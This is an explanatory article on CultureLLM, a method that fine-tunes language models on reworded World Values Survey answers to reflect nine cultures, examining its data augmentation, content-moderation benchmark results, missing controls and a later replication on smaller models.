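# CultureLLM: fine-tuning language models on World Values Survey answers

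## How CultureLLM turns 50 survey questions into training data

CultureLLM is a method for adapting a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to the values of a particular culture. It uses the World Values Survey (WVS), an international poll of people's values and beliefs that began in 1981. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) took 50 questions from the survey, used another language model to reword each one many times, and trained models to give the average answer of people in a given culture. The researchers, from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Microsoft Research, presented the work at NeurIPS 2024, one of the main machine-learning conferences.

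CultureLLM is meant to reduce a bias that comes from training text. Language models learn mostly from English writing, and several earlier studies had found that they lean towards Western views. Li and colleagues give the example of a question about whether men make better political leaders than women. In the WVS, respondents from Arabic-speaking countries tend to agree and respondents from the United States tend to disagree, so a model with a single default answer will misrepresent one group or the other.

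The cheapest remedy is prompting, which means instructing the model to answer as a person from the culture would, but this can only draw on what the model has already learned. *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models* (2025) also notes that role-play prompts assume the model has already learned about the culture. *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment* (2026) still lists the main drawback of prompting as weak results for "low-resource" cultures, those with little text in the training data. A more thorough remedy is to pre-train a model on a large body of text from the culture, as the makers of SeaLLM did for Southeast Asia and the makers of TaiwanLLM did for Taiwan. That takes computing power that most researchers cannot afford, and text that low-resource cultures by definition lack. Li and colleagues wanted to add new information about a culture in a quantity small enough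 to be affordable.

### The World Values Survey

The World Values Survey Association, a non-profit, runs the WVS. It has its legal seat in Stockholm, its secretariat in Vienna and its data archive in Madrid, according to its profile, *WVS Association (WVSA)*. Ronald Inglehart of the University of Michigan founded the survey, which grew out of the European Values Study. National teams now repeat it about every five years.

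CultureLLM uses the seventh wave of the World Values Survey, which ran from 2017 to 2022. According to the survey's record of that wave, it targeted everyone aged 18 or over living in a private household, whatever their citizenship or language. National teams drew probability samples, which select people by chance, and aimed for an effective size of at least 1,200 people, or 1,000 in countries with fewer than two million inhabitants. Large and diverse countries such as China and the United States had to reach 1,500. Argentina, one of the countries CultureLLM relies on, was among three that planned samples below the threshold. Most interviews were face to face, but the American team worked online and by telephone.

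Li and colleagues say the wave covered 80 countries, but the record of the version they used lists 64 countries and territories. The organisers later added India and Uzbekistan in a final update in April 2024, according to the European Values Study's *new dataset versions*. An eighth wave began in January 2024, according to the University of Michigan's *WVS World Values Survey*, so the answers used to train CultureLLM now come from the previous wave.

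### Fine-tuning, adapters and macro F1

Fine-tuning means further training a model that has already learned from a large body of text, using a small set of examples that each pair an input with the desired output. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to bring its outputs closer to the desired ones. Li and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5, a 2023 OpenAI model, for their main experiments, using the company's online service. Customers upload examples and can then query the fine-tuned model, but they don't get access to its weights.

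CultureLLM also repeats the work on Llama-2-70b-chat, a model whose weights Meta had released, by training adapters. An adapter is a small set of weights added to a model, whose original weights stay fixed. The paper uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adds a scaled product of two thin matrices, B and A, to each large weight matrix W and trains only B and A. A square matrix with 8,192 rows, a size that occurs in Llama-2-70b, holds about 67 million numbers. At the paper's rank of 64, B and A together hold about one million. Follow-up work such as *From Surveys to Narratives* (2025) also uses adapters, training a separate one on each culture's WVS answers, and then compares the adapters.

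CultureLLM tests its models mostly on classification, such as deciding whether a social media comment is offensive, and scores nearly all of these tests with macro F1. For each class, the F1 score combines precision P (the share of the model's assignments to that class that are right) with recall R (the share of true cases that the model finds) as 2PR/(P + R). Macro F1 is the plain average over the classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. Suppose that 10 comments in 100 are offensive and a classifier labels all 100 as harmless. Its accuracy is 90%, but its F1 is about 0.95 on the harmless class and 0 on the offensive class, so its macro F1 is only about 0.47.

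### Choosing the questions and the cultures

Li and colleagues expect opinions about family or elections to help a model judge offensive comments. They base this on attitude-behaviour consistency, a theory from social psychology which holds that people's opinions and conduct tend to agree. If that is right, a model that has learned a culture's opinions should also be better at predicting what its members will do, including what they will take offence at. The theory is a reason to train on survey answers, but only experiments can show whether the transfer happens in a language model.

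From the survey's 294 questions the authors picked 50 by hand, with two aims: to cover as many topics as possible and to use questions that a language model can answer clearly. They report that they consulted several cultural experts and several language models and kept the questions on which both had the same confidence. They do not say who the experts were or how they measured confidence. These 50 are the seed questions, and they fall under seven headings:

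- social values, chiefly views on family, gender and work
- migration and its effects on the country
- security in the neighbourhood
- science and technology
- religion
- ethics, with questions about government surveillance
- politics, with questions about the conduct of elections

Most of the seed questions cover social values, migration, security and elections, while only a handful cover religion or ethics. About a third of the set concerns local conditions rather than values. The security questions ask how often robberies, drug sales or street fights occur in the respondent's neighbourhood, and the political ones ask how often officials count votes fairly or voters are bribed. The answers depend heavily on where the respondent lives, so a model trained on them learns a population's view of its local conditions along with its norms.

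CultureLLM then rewrote each seed as a chatbot prompt. On the questionnaire, the statement "One of my main goals in life has been to make my parents proud" comes with four responses, from strong agreement to strong disagreement. The prompt version begins with an instruction to answer from 1 to 4, followed by the statement, the numbered options and a reminder to choose only one.

CultureLLM defines cultures by language and covers nine: Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, English, German, Korean, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish. English here means the United States. Where several countries share a language, CultureLLM averages the answers from representative countries, using Jordan and Iraq for Arabic and Mexico and Argentina for Spanish, after a manual check that their answers were consistent. Critics dispute both the use of language as a boundary and the averaging.

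Li and colleagues also give no rule for converting an average, which is usually a fraction, into a training answer, which has to be one of the listed options. The question about parents shows that the choice of rule matters. IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2024), an entry in the catalogue of the International Household Survey Network, gives the American responses, and a matching IHSN entry gives the Turkish ones. Both entries come from the release that CultureLLM used and give raw counts without survey weights.

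| Response | United States | Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agree strongly | 29.7% | 49.9% |
| 2. Agree | 49.9% | 38.6% |
| 3. Disagree | 17.2% | 9.3% |
| 4. Strongly disagree | 2.8% | 1.4% |

The American mean is 1.93 and the Turkish mean is 1.62, excluding the few people who gave no answer. Rounding to the nearest option gives "agree" for both countries, so the difference between them disappears from the training data. Taking the most common response instead gives "agree" for the United States and "agree strongly" for Turkey. Anyone reproducing CultureLLM from the paper alone would have to guess which method to use.

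### The training objective

For a culture d, the 50 seed questions and that culture's answers form a set of pairs, D = {(x, yᵈ)}. The question x is the same for every culture, and only the answer yᵈ changes. To the question about political leaders, the authors' training answer is "disagree" for English and "strongly agree" for Arabic. A procedure g, which they call semantic data augmentation, turns D into a larger set g(D), in which each question has new wording x′ and keeps its old answer yᵈ. The model they look for is

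f⋆ = argmin over f of 𝔼[ ℓ(f(x), yᵈ) ], with (x, yᵈ) ranging over D and g(D).

Here f(x) is the model's answer to question x, and ℓ is a loss, a number that grows as that answer departs from the recorded one. 𝔼 is the average over all the examples, both seeds and rewordings, and "argmin" selects the model with the smallest average loss. The goal is to find the model that comes closest to giving the culture's recorded answer however the question is phrased.

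The first version of the paper had a slightly different formula, in which Li and colleagues added the loss on a seed question to the loss on a reworded one. Read literally, that formula gives the 50 seeds as much total weight as all the rewordings. In the published version every example counts equally, so with 500 rewordings the seeds get one eleventh of the weight. The model therefore learns mostly from the generated text, so the quality of that text matters a good deal.

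### Rewording the questions

Li and colleagues considered fifty examples too few for reliable fine-tuning, so they created more by rewording the survey questions. They used GPT-4 only for the rewording and took every answer from the survey. They decided against having a strong model such as GPT-4 write new questions and answers about each culture, because output steered by a prompt alone tends to become repetitive and GPT-4's own cultural biases would enter the data. They also saw training on many phrasings of one question as a way to exploit a known weakness of language models, whose answers can change when the phrasing of a prompt changes.

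The augmentation has two stages, the first working on whole sentences and the second on single words.

1. GPT-4 receives a seed question and a request for sentences with a different structure and the same meaning.
2. BERT, an older and much smaller language model, converts the seed and each paraphrase into vectors, lists of numbers that represent a text. The authors compute the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way, and keep a paraphrase only if the cosine exceeds 0.8.
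3. NLTK, a standard software toolkit for processing text, finds the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in the surviving paraphrases. Blanks take the place of the words that can vary, and the result is a template.
4. GPT-4 proposes synonyms that fit the context of each blank, and the program fills in some of them at random.
5. The finished sentences go through the similarity filter once more.

CultureLLM uses 5 templates per question and 2 finished sentences per template, which gives 50 × 5 × 2 = 500 generated examples, or 550 with the 50 seeds included.

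CultureLLM uses the question about parents as its running example, which shows both how the procedure works and where it goes wrong. One of GPT-4's paraphrases contains the phrase "making my parents dignified", and another contains "to bring vanity to my parents has been a central life goal". Both passed the filter. The second became a template with blanks for "vanity" and several other words. One of the sentences generated from that template is about bringing "pride" to one's parents, but another is still about bringing them "vanity".

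"Pride" restores the original meaning, but "vanity" does not, because it means conceit or emptiness rather than the pride people hope to give their parents. The new sentence still keeps the original survey answer, so a culture that agreed with the survey's statement goes into the training data as agreeing with one that no interviewer asked about. The filter can easily miss this kind of error because sentences that differ by one word in about fifteen usually have similar vectors, and BERT tends to place words close together when they appear in similar contexts, whether or not they mean the same thing.

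To check how common such errors are, Li and colleagues hired 25 men and 25 women, aged 22 to 26 and with strong English, to compare 100 generated sentences with their seeds. A score of 5 meant no discernible difference in meaning, 4 meant minor variations around the same core, and 1 meant distinctly different ideas. The mean was 4.60. GPT-4 and Gemini Pro, a Google model, also rated the pairs, giving means of 4.99 and 4.93. The paper's headline figure of 96.5% similarity draws on all three ratings. The human mean alone is 92% of the maximum and is more trustworthy, partly because GPT-4 was rating its own paraphrases.

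A human score of 4.60 is good evidence that most of the rewordings keep their meaning, but weaker evidence about how many don't. The paper gives 0.28 beside the mean, presumably a standard deviation, without specifying whether it is across raters or sentence pairs. If it is across pairs, at most one pair in the hundred can have averaged as low as 2, and errors like the "vanity" sentence are rare. If it is across raters, a dozen pairs could have scored that low and the mean could still be 4.60, provided the rest were near perfect. The paper reports that GPT-4's sentences were also checked by hand, yet it uses the "vanity" sentence as an example of successful augmentation. Any single bad sentence probably does little damage, because each seed has ten rewordings and the sound ones train the model in the right direction.

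### One model per culture, or one for all

Li and colleagues trained nine culture-specific models, each on the examples from only one culture. CultureLLM-Ar, for example, was trained on the Arabic answers and CultureLLM-Tr on the Turkish ones. They also trained a single model, CultureLLM-One, on all nine sets of 550 examples, 4,950 in total.

In the pooled data, the same question appears with up to four different answers, and a model with no further information could do no better than a compromise between them. CultureLLM therefore uses a different system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the user's text, for each culture. The prompt for the Arabic examples is "You are an Arabic chatbot that knows Arabic very well". During testing, a sentence of this form precedes every input, even for the culture-specific models. The sentence names a language but no country or values, so CultureLLM-One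 has to learn from the examples which opinions go with each language name.

All of the training data is in English, even for the Arabic and Korean models. Li and colleagues explain that the WVS "is all in English", which is true of the text they worked from but not of the survey. National teams had to translate the questionnaire into every language spoken by at least 15% of the country's population, and most respondents outside the English-speaking countries will have heard the questions in their own language. Li and colleagues also give better, practical reasons. Training data is scarce in many of the languages, GPT-3.5 works best in English, and they expected cross-lingual transfer, in which a model applies what it learned in one language when it works in another. They also tried fine-tuning on translated data, but the English data produced better results.

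Li and colleagues put the cost of fine-tuning one culture-specific model through OpenAI's service at $6, or $54 for all nine. Adding a tenth would take another $6 and survey answers from that culture to the same 50 questions, since the reworded questions already exist.

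## The authors' evidence that the method works

Li and colleagues tested their models on 59 sets of labelled text in the nine languages (68,607 items in total) and on 65 open-ended questions. Their fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 scored clearly higher than GPT-3.5 and about as high as GPT-4, a much stronger model. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the 2024 results matter today mainly as evidence about the method.

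### The tests

Most of the labelled sets come from research on content moderation, and in their conference slides Li and colleagues file the results under that heading. In 42 of the 59 sets the model has to pick out offensive language, hate speech or abuse. The others deal with bias, threats, spam and a few related categories. A typical set is a sample of 1,000 tweets or news comments from a public dataset that already had labels. (The paper's subtotals for Korean, Portuguese and Turkish are wrong, but the sizes of the individual sets do add up to 68,607.)

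The prompt for detecting offensive language begins "if the following sentence is offensive, just say "OFF"" and asks for "NOT_OFF" otherwise, without an explanation. The comment comes next. The instruction is in English even when the comment is not, and the prompt includes no worked examples. Only the system prompt indicates a culture, by describing the model as, say, an Arabic chatbot.

None of these prompts is about the values in the survey. A higher score is evidence of cultural learning only if opinions about family, migration or elections carry over to judgements about insults, as attitude-behaviour consistency would predict. That is a lot to expect, given the "task adaptation gap" that *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment* describes in most methods that generate cultural training data. The data reflect general cultural knowledge, which is not enough when people apply the model to a practical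 task. If CultureLLM's gains are cultural, it has overcome this problem using 50 survey questions.

Some of the 59 sets are not independent of each other. Six of the eleven Spanish sets come from one collection of comments on immigration news. Two of the five German sets contain the same 469 tweets, labelled by a different expert in each set. The researchers who collected those tweets had found that people's judgements of hate speech were unreliable.

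### Scores on the classification tests

On average across the tests, the culture-specific models beat GPT-3.5 by 8.1%, Gemini Pro by 9.5% and a baseline with added text from Wikipedia by 7.94%. Li and colleagues describe the culture-specific models as comparable to GPT-4 and better on some tasks. CultureLLM-One, the single model for all nine cultures, beat GPT-3.5 by a little over 4%.

The paper doesn't specify whether these are percentages of the baseline score or percentage points. CultureLLM-One's average macro F1 is 0.597, against 0.556 for GPT-3.5, a gain of 4.1 points, or 7.4% of the baseline, so "more than 4%" must mean points. The 8.1% is almost certainly in points too, which would put the average for the culture-specific models at about 0.64.

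The gain is too large to be explained by luck in the choice of comments. An F1 score based on 1,000 comments has a margin of error of about three points either way, or more where one class is rare, but such errors largely cancel out over 59 sets. Variation between training runs is harder to rule out, because fine-tuning the same model twice on the same data can give somewhat different results, and the authors mention no repeated runs.

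The detailed figures for CultureLLM-One show where the gains are:

| Culture | Test sets | GPT-3.5 | CultureLLM-One | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 10 | 0.517 | 0.583 | +6.6 |
| Bengali | 6 | 0.567 | 0.597 | +3.0 |
| Chinese | 3 | 0.448 | 0.536 | +8.8 |
| English | 6 | 0.526 | 0.589 | +6.3 |
| German | 5 | 0.609 | 0.662 | +5.3 |
| Korean | 6 | 0.642 | 0.571 | −7.1 |
| Portuguese | 5 | 0.593 | 0.627 | +3.4 |
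| Spanish | 11 | 0.517 | 0.596 | +7.9 |
| Turkish | 7 | 0.587 | 0.609 | +2.2 |

The English results don't fit the authors' explanation well. They designed the method to correct a Western bias, yet fine-tuning on American survey answers seems to improve GPT-3.5 on English comments about twice as much as fine-tuning on Bangladeshi answers improves it on Bengali ones. The culture-specific models also do best in English, Chinese and Spanish. Li and colleagues report that CultureLLM beats GPT-4 by a wide margin on tasks in high-resource languages, where the method was least needed.

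Korean is the exception. CultureLLM-Ko, the model trained only on Korean answers, averages 0.646, which is no real improvement on GPT-3.5's 0.642, and CultureLLM-One does much worse than either. The authors suggest that this is because the base models have had little exposure to Korean culture. But CultureLLM is supposed to solve that problem, so the authors are in effect conceding that the method failed for Korean.

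The choice of tests may be partly to blame. The paper describes one of the six Korean sets, CADD, as English posts from Reddit, and its descriptions of two others, AbuseEval and a collection of tweets by Waseem and Hovy, don't mention Korean either. There is no reason why Korean survey answers should help a model judge posts by English-speaking Reddit users. But the choice of tests can't explain why CultureLLM-One does so badly, because it trails CultureLLM-Ko by 12 points on the three hate-speech sets, which are Korean, and by only 4 or 5 points on the three doubtful ones.

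### The other baselines

For the Wikipedia baseline, Li and colleagues searched Wikipedia for each culture and added what they found to the system prompt, a simple form of retrieval-augmented generation. This made almost no difference to GPT-3.5, perhaps because the texts were a poor match for the task. The Portuguese text covers Portugal, including the origin of its name and its number of World Heritage Sites, but the Portuguese test comments come from Brazil. The Spanish text is about Spain, but the survey answers come from Mexico and Argentina. Even when the country is right, the text is mostly about history and cultural heritage, with hardly anything about what people there find offensive.

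A prompt containing the culture's answers to the same 50 questions would have been a much harder baseline to beat. GPT-3.5 would then have had all the information CultureLLM learns from, without any fine-tuning. The paper doesn't make this comparison, so it can't show that fine-tuning was necessary.

The authors also compared CultureLLM with models that other groups had built for particular cultures. On the Chinese tests, CultureLLM-Zh averaged 0.547, against 0.394 for TaiwanLLM and 0.297 for SeaLLM. On the Korean tests, CultureLLM-Ko scored 0.646, against 0.499 for SeaLLM and 0.579 for CultureBank, which draws on cultural knowledge collected from online communities. These margins are big, but unmodified GPT-3.5 already scored 0.448 on Chinese and 0.642 on Korean, so nearly all of the Korean advantage and a good part of the Chinese one come from starting with GPT-3.5. SeaLLM was also built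 for Southeast Asia, which includes neither China nor Korea. CultureBank did better than CultureLLM-One on both the Korean and the Arabic tests.

The authors also tried the method on a tenth culture, training a model on Greek survey answers and testing it on two sets of Greek comments. Macro F1 rose from 0.477 to 0.520 on one set and from 0.377 to 0.446 on the other, an average gain of 5.6 points. This result is useful because it suggests that the method isn't tuned to the original nine cultures, although both sets again test for offensive language.

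### Open-ended questions

For the open-ended test, GPT-4 wrote 65 questions on the survey's seven topics. GPT-3.5 and the culture-specific models answered them, and Gemini Pro chose the answer that was "more socially aligned" with the culture. Li and colleagues didn't use GPT-4 as the judge because it might favour other GPT models. Their score is the number of wins for CultureLLM minus the number for GPT-3.5, divided by 65, so 0 means they won equally often and 1 means CultureLLM won on every question.

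CultureLLM came out ahead in eight of the nine cultures. It scored 0.615 for Korean, 0.569 for Portuguese, 0.492 for English, 0.462 for German, 0.369 for Bengali, 0.215 each for Arabic, Chinese and Spanish, and −0.062 for Turkish. A score of 0.215 means 14 more wins than losses, for example 39 to 25 with one question undecided. A judge tossing a coin would produce a gap at least that wide about one time in ten, so those three results are weak individually, but chance is a much less likely explanation for coming out ahead in eight cultures out of nine.

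It is less clear what the judge was rewarding. Korean has the highest score here and no improvement at all on the classification tests, so the two kinds of test can't be measuring quite the same thing. In the paper's sample answers, GPT-3.5 tends to go through several perspectives and call for respect, whereas CultureLLM gives a short, definite opinion. The authors count this as an advantage for users, and it may well be one. But a judge looking for the answer that fits a particular culture will probably favor one that takes a position, even if the judge is bad at predicting what people in that culture think. Nobody from the nine cultures rated the answers, and Gemini Pro, the judge, may have been bad at predicting their views, since it scored 9.5 points below CultureLLM on the tests that the authors treat as measures of cultural understanding.

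### Which parts of the method matter

Li and colleagues also ran ablations, experiments that leave out part of a method to see what it contributes. They compared GPT-3.5 with versions fine-tuned on the 50 seed questions alone, on the seeds plus GPT-4's paraphrases of whole sentences, and on the full data, which also uses synonyms. Fine-tuning on the seeds alone improved results on some tasks and worsened them on others, including the Korean ones. Adding the generated text improved results on most tasks, and the authors conclude that both stages of rewording are necessary. In a similar ablation of CultureLLM-One, the partial versions averaged 0.563 to 0.569, about one point above GPT-3.5, and the full version averaged 0.597. The authors don't state whether the partial versions had as many training examples as the full one, so some of the gain they credit to synonyms could come from the number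 of examples.

It is strange that the rewordings matter this much, because they add no information about a culture beyond the survey answers in the 50 seeds. The authors think a model must be trained on an opinion in many forms before it learns it. That is plausible, because fine-tuning on 50 examples may hardly change a large model. But the rewordings also give the model 500 more examples of replying with only one of the listed options. Replying this way improves scores on the moderation tests, whichever culture's answers the model was trained on.

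The authors also varied the number of generated rewordings, trying 0, 100, 500 and 1,000 examples. Scores on most tasks rose up to 500, then fell on all tasks at 1,000. The authors attribute the fall to overfitting, in which a model learns its training examples too closely and does worse on everything else. Two measures of the training data were also best at 500 examples. One was perplexity, which is high when a language model predicts a text poorly. The authors took high perplexity as a sign of informative examples. The other was diversity gain, the average distance between each new example and the nearest existing one, after a model has converted both to vectors. The authors don't mention using separate data to choose the number of examples. If they chose 500 because it did best on the test sets, the headline gain is slightly inflated, because it is the best of four attempts.

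CultureLLM finds that English training data work better than translated data, but its translations started from the English questions. Training on the national survey teams' own questionnaires might have given a different result.

### Llama-2 and general abilities

The method also worked on Llama-2-70b-chat, but the gain was less than a quarter of the one on GPT-3.5. Average macro F1 rose from 0.3909 to 0.4093 with a separate adapter for each culture, and to 0.3997 with a single adapter for all of them. The first gain is 1.8 points, or 4.7% of the baseline. Neither figure matches the 2.17% in the paper's text, which may come from averaging over tasks instead of cultures, but the authors don't explain it. Scores rose for all nine cultures, by between 0.4 points for Turkish and 3.2 for Chinese. That consistency is good evidence that the training helps a second model, though *From Surveys to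 Narratives* later reported mixed results on smaller models.

Llama-2's scores are also very low. Tossing a coin gives a macro F1 of 0.5 on a two-class test with equal classes, and about 0.45 if one comment in five is offensive. Llama-2 averages 0.39, so it probably has some basic fault, such as flagging far too many comments or ignoring the requested format. Training that partly corrects such a fault will raise the score even if it teaches the model nothing about a culture.

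Fine-tuning can also damage a model's existing abilities, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Li and colleagues checked for this with GSM8K, a set of math word problems, and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of difficult language and reasoning tasks. The fine-tuned GPT-3.5 models did as well as the original on most of these tasks and sometimes better. On Llama-2, the GSM8K score stayed within 0.1 points of its original 56.8 for every culture. The average BBH score rose from 51.2 to 53.3. The Chinese adapter scored 56.6, but the English one fell to 48.8.

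This is reassuring about forgetting, but the improvement on BBH raises a question about the main results. The authors speculate that there are "latent relations" between cultural data and general reasoning. A simpler explanation is that survey training gives the model practice in choosing from a list of options, which is the format of many BBH tasks. If so, the same practice could also raise moderation scores.

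### Missing controls

The authors try to address the worry that the gains come from overlap between the survey questions and the tests. In the main text, they cite an appendix as showing that the seed data are not the source of the improvement. The appendix contains no correlation or other measurement. In it, the authors give reasons why survey data should be relevant to each task, arguing for instance that attitudes to privacy bear on spam filtering. If anything, that relevance would suggest that the seed data do contribute to the improvement.

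Li and colleagues discuss the limitations of their work only briefly. They note that most of their evaluation used only classification tasks and that their rewordings vary only sentences and words. They also write that they didn't apply the method to large open models, which is hard to reconcile with their own Llama-2 experiment. In the first version of the paper, they acknowledged that letting a few countries stand for all Arabic or Spanish speakers might introduce bias, but they left this out of the final version. They do warn that results may change with new versions of ChatGPT. Repeating the main experiments exactly requires the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5, which only OpenAI can provide.

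The most needed experiment is one in which the training answers are wrong. The authors could have trained a model on Korean answers and tested it on Arabic comments, or shuffled the answers so that they belonged to no culture. If those models had also improved by eight points, the gains would have nothing to do with culture. The closest test in the paper is the comparison with CultureLLM-One, which was trained on answers from all nine cultures and scored lower than the culture-specific models. The authors suggest that data from different cultures interfere with one another, which would mean that the content of the answers matters. But the amount of data could also explain the lower score, because CultureLLM-One trained on 4,950 examples and the authors had already found that performance falls when a culture-specific model gets 1,000.

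## Whether the gains come from learning a culture's values

The argument that CultureLLM's gains are cultural is that survey answers express people's values, values guide what people find offensive, and a language model trained on the answers applies those values in its own judgements. If so, learning to disagree with a statement about male political leaders would change whether a model judges a tweet to be offensive.

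### What psychologists found about attitudes and behaviour

Li and colleagues take the link between values and judgements from a 1981 chapter by the psychologists Russell Fazio and Mark Zanna, "Direct experience and attitude-behavior consistency", which they cite for a "strong relationship between attitude and behavior". That relationship depends partly on direct experience. Three years earlier, in *On the predictive validity of attitudes*, Fazio and Zanna had reported that attitudes predict behaviour better when people form them through direct experience. In a second experiment, they led some participants to believe that they held their attitudes confidently and led others to doubt theirs. The first group then acted more consistently with their attitudes.

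A 1969 review found that people's stated attitudes bear little relation to what they do, but later research showed that the relation can be strong under certain conditions. Fazio (2007), in *Attitudes as Object-Evaluation Associations of Varying Strength*, answered the question of whether attitudes and behaviour are related with a "resounding 'sometimes'". Glasman and Albarracín (2006), in *Forming Attitudes That Predict Future Behavior*, reported that average correlations between attitudes and behaviour in earlier work ranged from −0.20 to 0.73. Their own meta-analysis of newly formed attitudes, with 4,598 participants, found that attitudes predict behaviour best when they are stable and easy to recall.

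Some of these conditions count against CultureLLM. Attitudes predict behaviour better when both concern the same thing, but a question about vote counting has little to do with an insult on Twitter. Attitudes that people report to others can also be poor guides to what they do in private, and most WVS interviews were face to face. But Fazio's theory holds that a strong attitude comes to mind as soon as a person encounters its object and affects how they see it. Someone hostile to immigration may well read a comment about immigrants differently from someone who welcomes it. So the argument is plausible for tests on topics that the survey covers, such as comments on immigration news, but weak for tests on spam.

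In *From Surveys to Narratives*, M. Farid Adilazuarda and three colleagues cite the same 1981 chapter for the opposite point, that people's attitudes and behaviour often diverge. They conclude that survey answers may be a poor guide to behaviour. Each team cites only half of the finding, which is that attitudes predict behaviour under some conditions but not others. The psychological research is about whether one person's attitude predicts that person's behaviour, so it can't show what a language model will learn from a country's average answers.

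### Rebuilding CultureLLM on other models

Adilazuarda and colleagues also tested the argument by training four newer but much smaller models on CultureLLM's reworded survey questions, with a separate adapter for each culture. They ran the models on the same 59 sets of comments plus a Greek one. One model was the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which has only learned to continue text. The other three were instruction-tuned, meaning their developers had trained them further to follow requests.

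| Model | F1 before | F1 after | Invalid replies before | Invalid replies after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 23.77 | 27.21 | 20.1% | 14.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 30.00 | 27.98 | 21.2% | 10.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 40.43 | 39.22 | 13.2% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.13 | 48.49 | 9.4% | 0% |

Survey training improved only the base model, which gained in eight of the ten cultures. All four models gave fewer invalid replies (ones that don't answer the question). In one invalid reply, a model continued an English tweet instead of judging it. In others, the model repeated the question and then began to copy the comment.

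The researchers conclude that the training mainly improved instruction-following. Their set-up makes this likely. Each training example had a question with numbered options, followed by the answer, under fixed headings. Most test prompts had the same headings and numbered options, so practice on one carried over to the other. The strongest evidence is the instruction-tuned Llama, whose score went down even though its invalid replies fell by half. If it had also learned something useful about each culture, its score should have risen. More than half of the drop comes from Spanish, where F1 fell from 39 to 26. Scoring only the comments to which a model gave valid replies both before and after training would have separated the two effects, but the paper doesn't include this comparison.

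GPT-3.5 follows instructions better than these small models, so the same explanation may not apply to the original 8.1-point gain. But Li and colleagues mention that GPT-3.5 sometimes answered that the intention behind a sentence couldn't be determined without context. Such answers get no credit on a classification test, and training the model to choose a label would raise its score. Li and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

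An experiment in the appendix of *From Surveys to Narratives* gives further reason to doubt that the gains come from learning a culture's values. The researchers trained a single adapter on all ten cultures' answers together. With instruction-tuned Llama, it averaged 34.57, compared with 27.98 for adapters trained on one culture each, and it beat the matching culture's adapter in nine of the ten cultures. The survey data format described in the paper doesn't name the culture, so the pooled adapter was trained on conflicting answers to the same question with no indication of which culture each came from. It had about ten times as much training data, which may explain its lead, but it can hardly have learned ten sets of values. With the base model, the pooled and separate adapters did about equally well.

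Adilazuarda and colleagues also checked for damage to factual knowledge using MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects. In their table, the instruction-tuned Llama falls from 45.38 to an average of 42.78, although they write that it improved. The base model falls from 35.05 to an average of 33.57, but it scored 48.67 with the Bengali adapter and 19.74 with the Turkish one. Both adapters were trained on the same questions and differed only in the answers, and Turkish opinions about family and religion can't make a model worse at biology. One possible cause is that an adapter learns to prefer certain positions in a list because its culture's answers happened to fall there. This could also affect the moderation tests, where "offensive" was usually option 1.

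### Testing adapters on other cultures' comments

If an adapter has learned its culture's values, it should do better on that culture's comments than adapters for other cultures do. This is part of the control experiment that the original paper lacked, and Adilazuarda and colleagues ran it for every pair of cultures. They summarised the results with a score they call C-DIST. If Mᵢⱼ is the F1 score of culture i's adapter on culture j's tests, and there are n cultures, then

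C-DIST = (1/n) Σᵢ ( Mᵢᵢ / maxⱼ Mⱼᵢ ).

C-DIST divides each adapter's score on its own culture's tests by the best score any adapter achieved on those tests, then averages these ratios across cultures. Suppose there are only two cultures, Arabic and Korean. On the Arabic tests, the Arabic adapter scores 0.40 and the Korean adapter 0.50. On the Korean tests, the Arabic adapter scores 0.45 and the Korean adapter 0.60. The ratios are 0.40/0.50 = 0.8 for Arabic and 0.60/0.60 = 1 for Korean, so C-DIST is their average, 0.9.

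A C-DIST of 1.0 doesn't show that a model has kept cultures distinct, though the researchers treat it as the ideal and lower scores as a sign that the cultures have blurred together. Two identical adapters would also score 1.0, because they would tie on every test and both ratios would be 1. The score can also fall for reasons unrelated to culture, as in the example, where the Korean adapter is the better of the two on everything. Qwen's C-DIST of 0.92, the highest that any model reached with survey data alone, may mean only that its adapters are much alike.

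For instruction-tuned Llama, C-DIST was 0.76. A fairer comparison, using the full grid of scores in the appendix, is between each culture's matching adapter and the other nine. On average, the matching adapter reached 76% of the best score on its culture's tests, and the mismatched adapters reached 72%. But in six of the ten cultures, the matching adapter did worse than the average mismatched one.

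By the grid's labels, the Spanish adapter was the best on the tests for eight of the ten cultures, including the English, German and Turkish ones. On the Arabic tests, the Arabic adapter's score was only 42% of the Spanish adapter's. The researchers describe the reverse pattern, with every adapter doing well on the Spanish tests, but their formula for C-DIST fits the labels. Mexican and Argentine opinions are unlikely to have taught the Spanish adapter what offends people in Turkey or Germany. It more likely learned the general task of replying properly better than the others did.

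### Adding Wikipedia and social norms

Adilazuarda and colleagues then supplemented the survey answers with text about each culture from Wikipedia and NormAd. NormAd is a collection of short scenarios about social norms, each with background on the country and a rule of thumb. In a British example, Elena texts Tom to ask whether it is a good time to visit, then asks whether she should leave by a certain time, and the model has to judge whether her behaviour is socially acceptable. Judging such scenarios is much closer to moderating comments than answering a survey question about one's goals in life.

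Each cell below gives C-DIST followed by F1 on the cultural tests.

| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey only | 0.76 / 29.6 | 0.81 / 39.2 | 0.92 / 48.1 |
| Survey and Wikipedia | 0.78 / 31.2 | 0.80 / 37.3 | 0.90 / 46.0 |
| Survey and NormAd | 0.89 / 40.9 | 0.83 / 40.0 | 0.94 / 47.7 |
| All three | 0.76 / 38.2 | 0.73 / 37.9 | 0.86 / 44.1 |

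The researchers write that the added text consistently improves C-DIST, but only the text from NormAd did so. Wikipedia text lowered C-DIST for Gemma and Qwen, and using all three sources lowered it further. The Wikipedia articles were again a poor match for some of the tests, and even the one for English was about England, not the United States. Only Llama had a better F1 score than before any training.

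Even for Llama with NormAd, much of the large rise in C-DIST comes from all the adapters improving together. In the published grid, the matching adapters now average 88% of the best score, but the mismatched ones have also risen, from 72% to 80%. The gap between them grew from about 4 points to 8, so the adapters did become somewhat more specialised.

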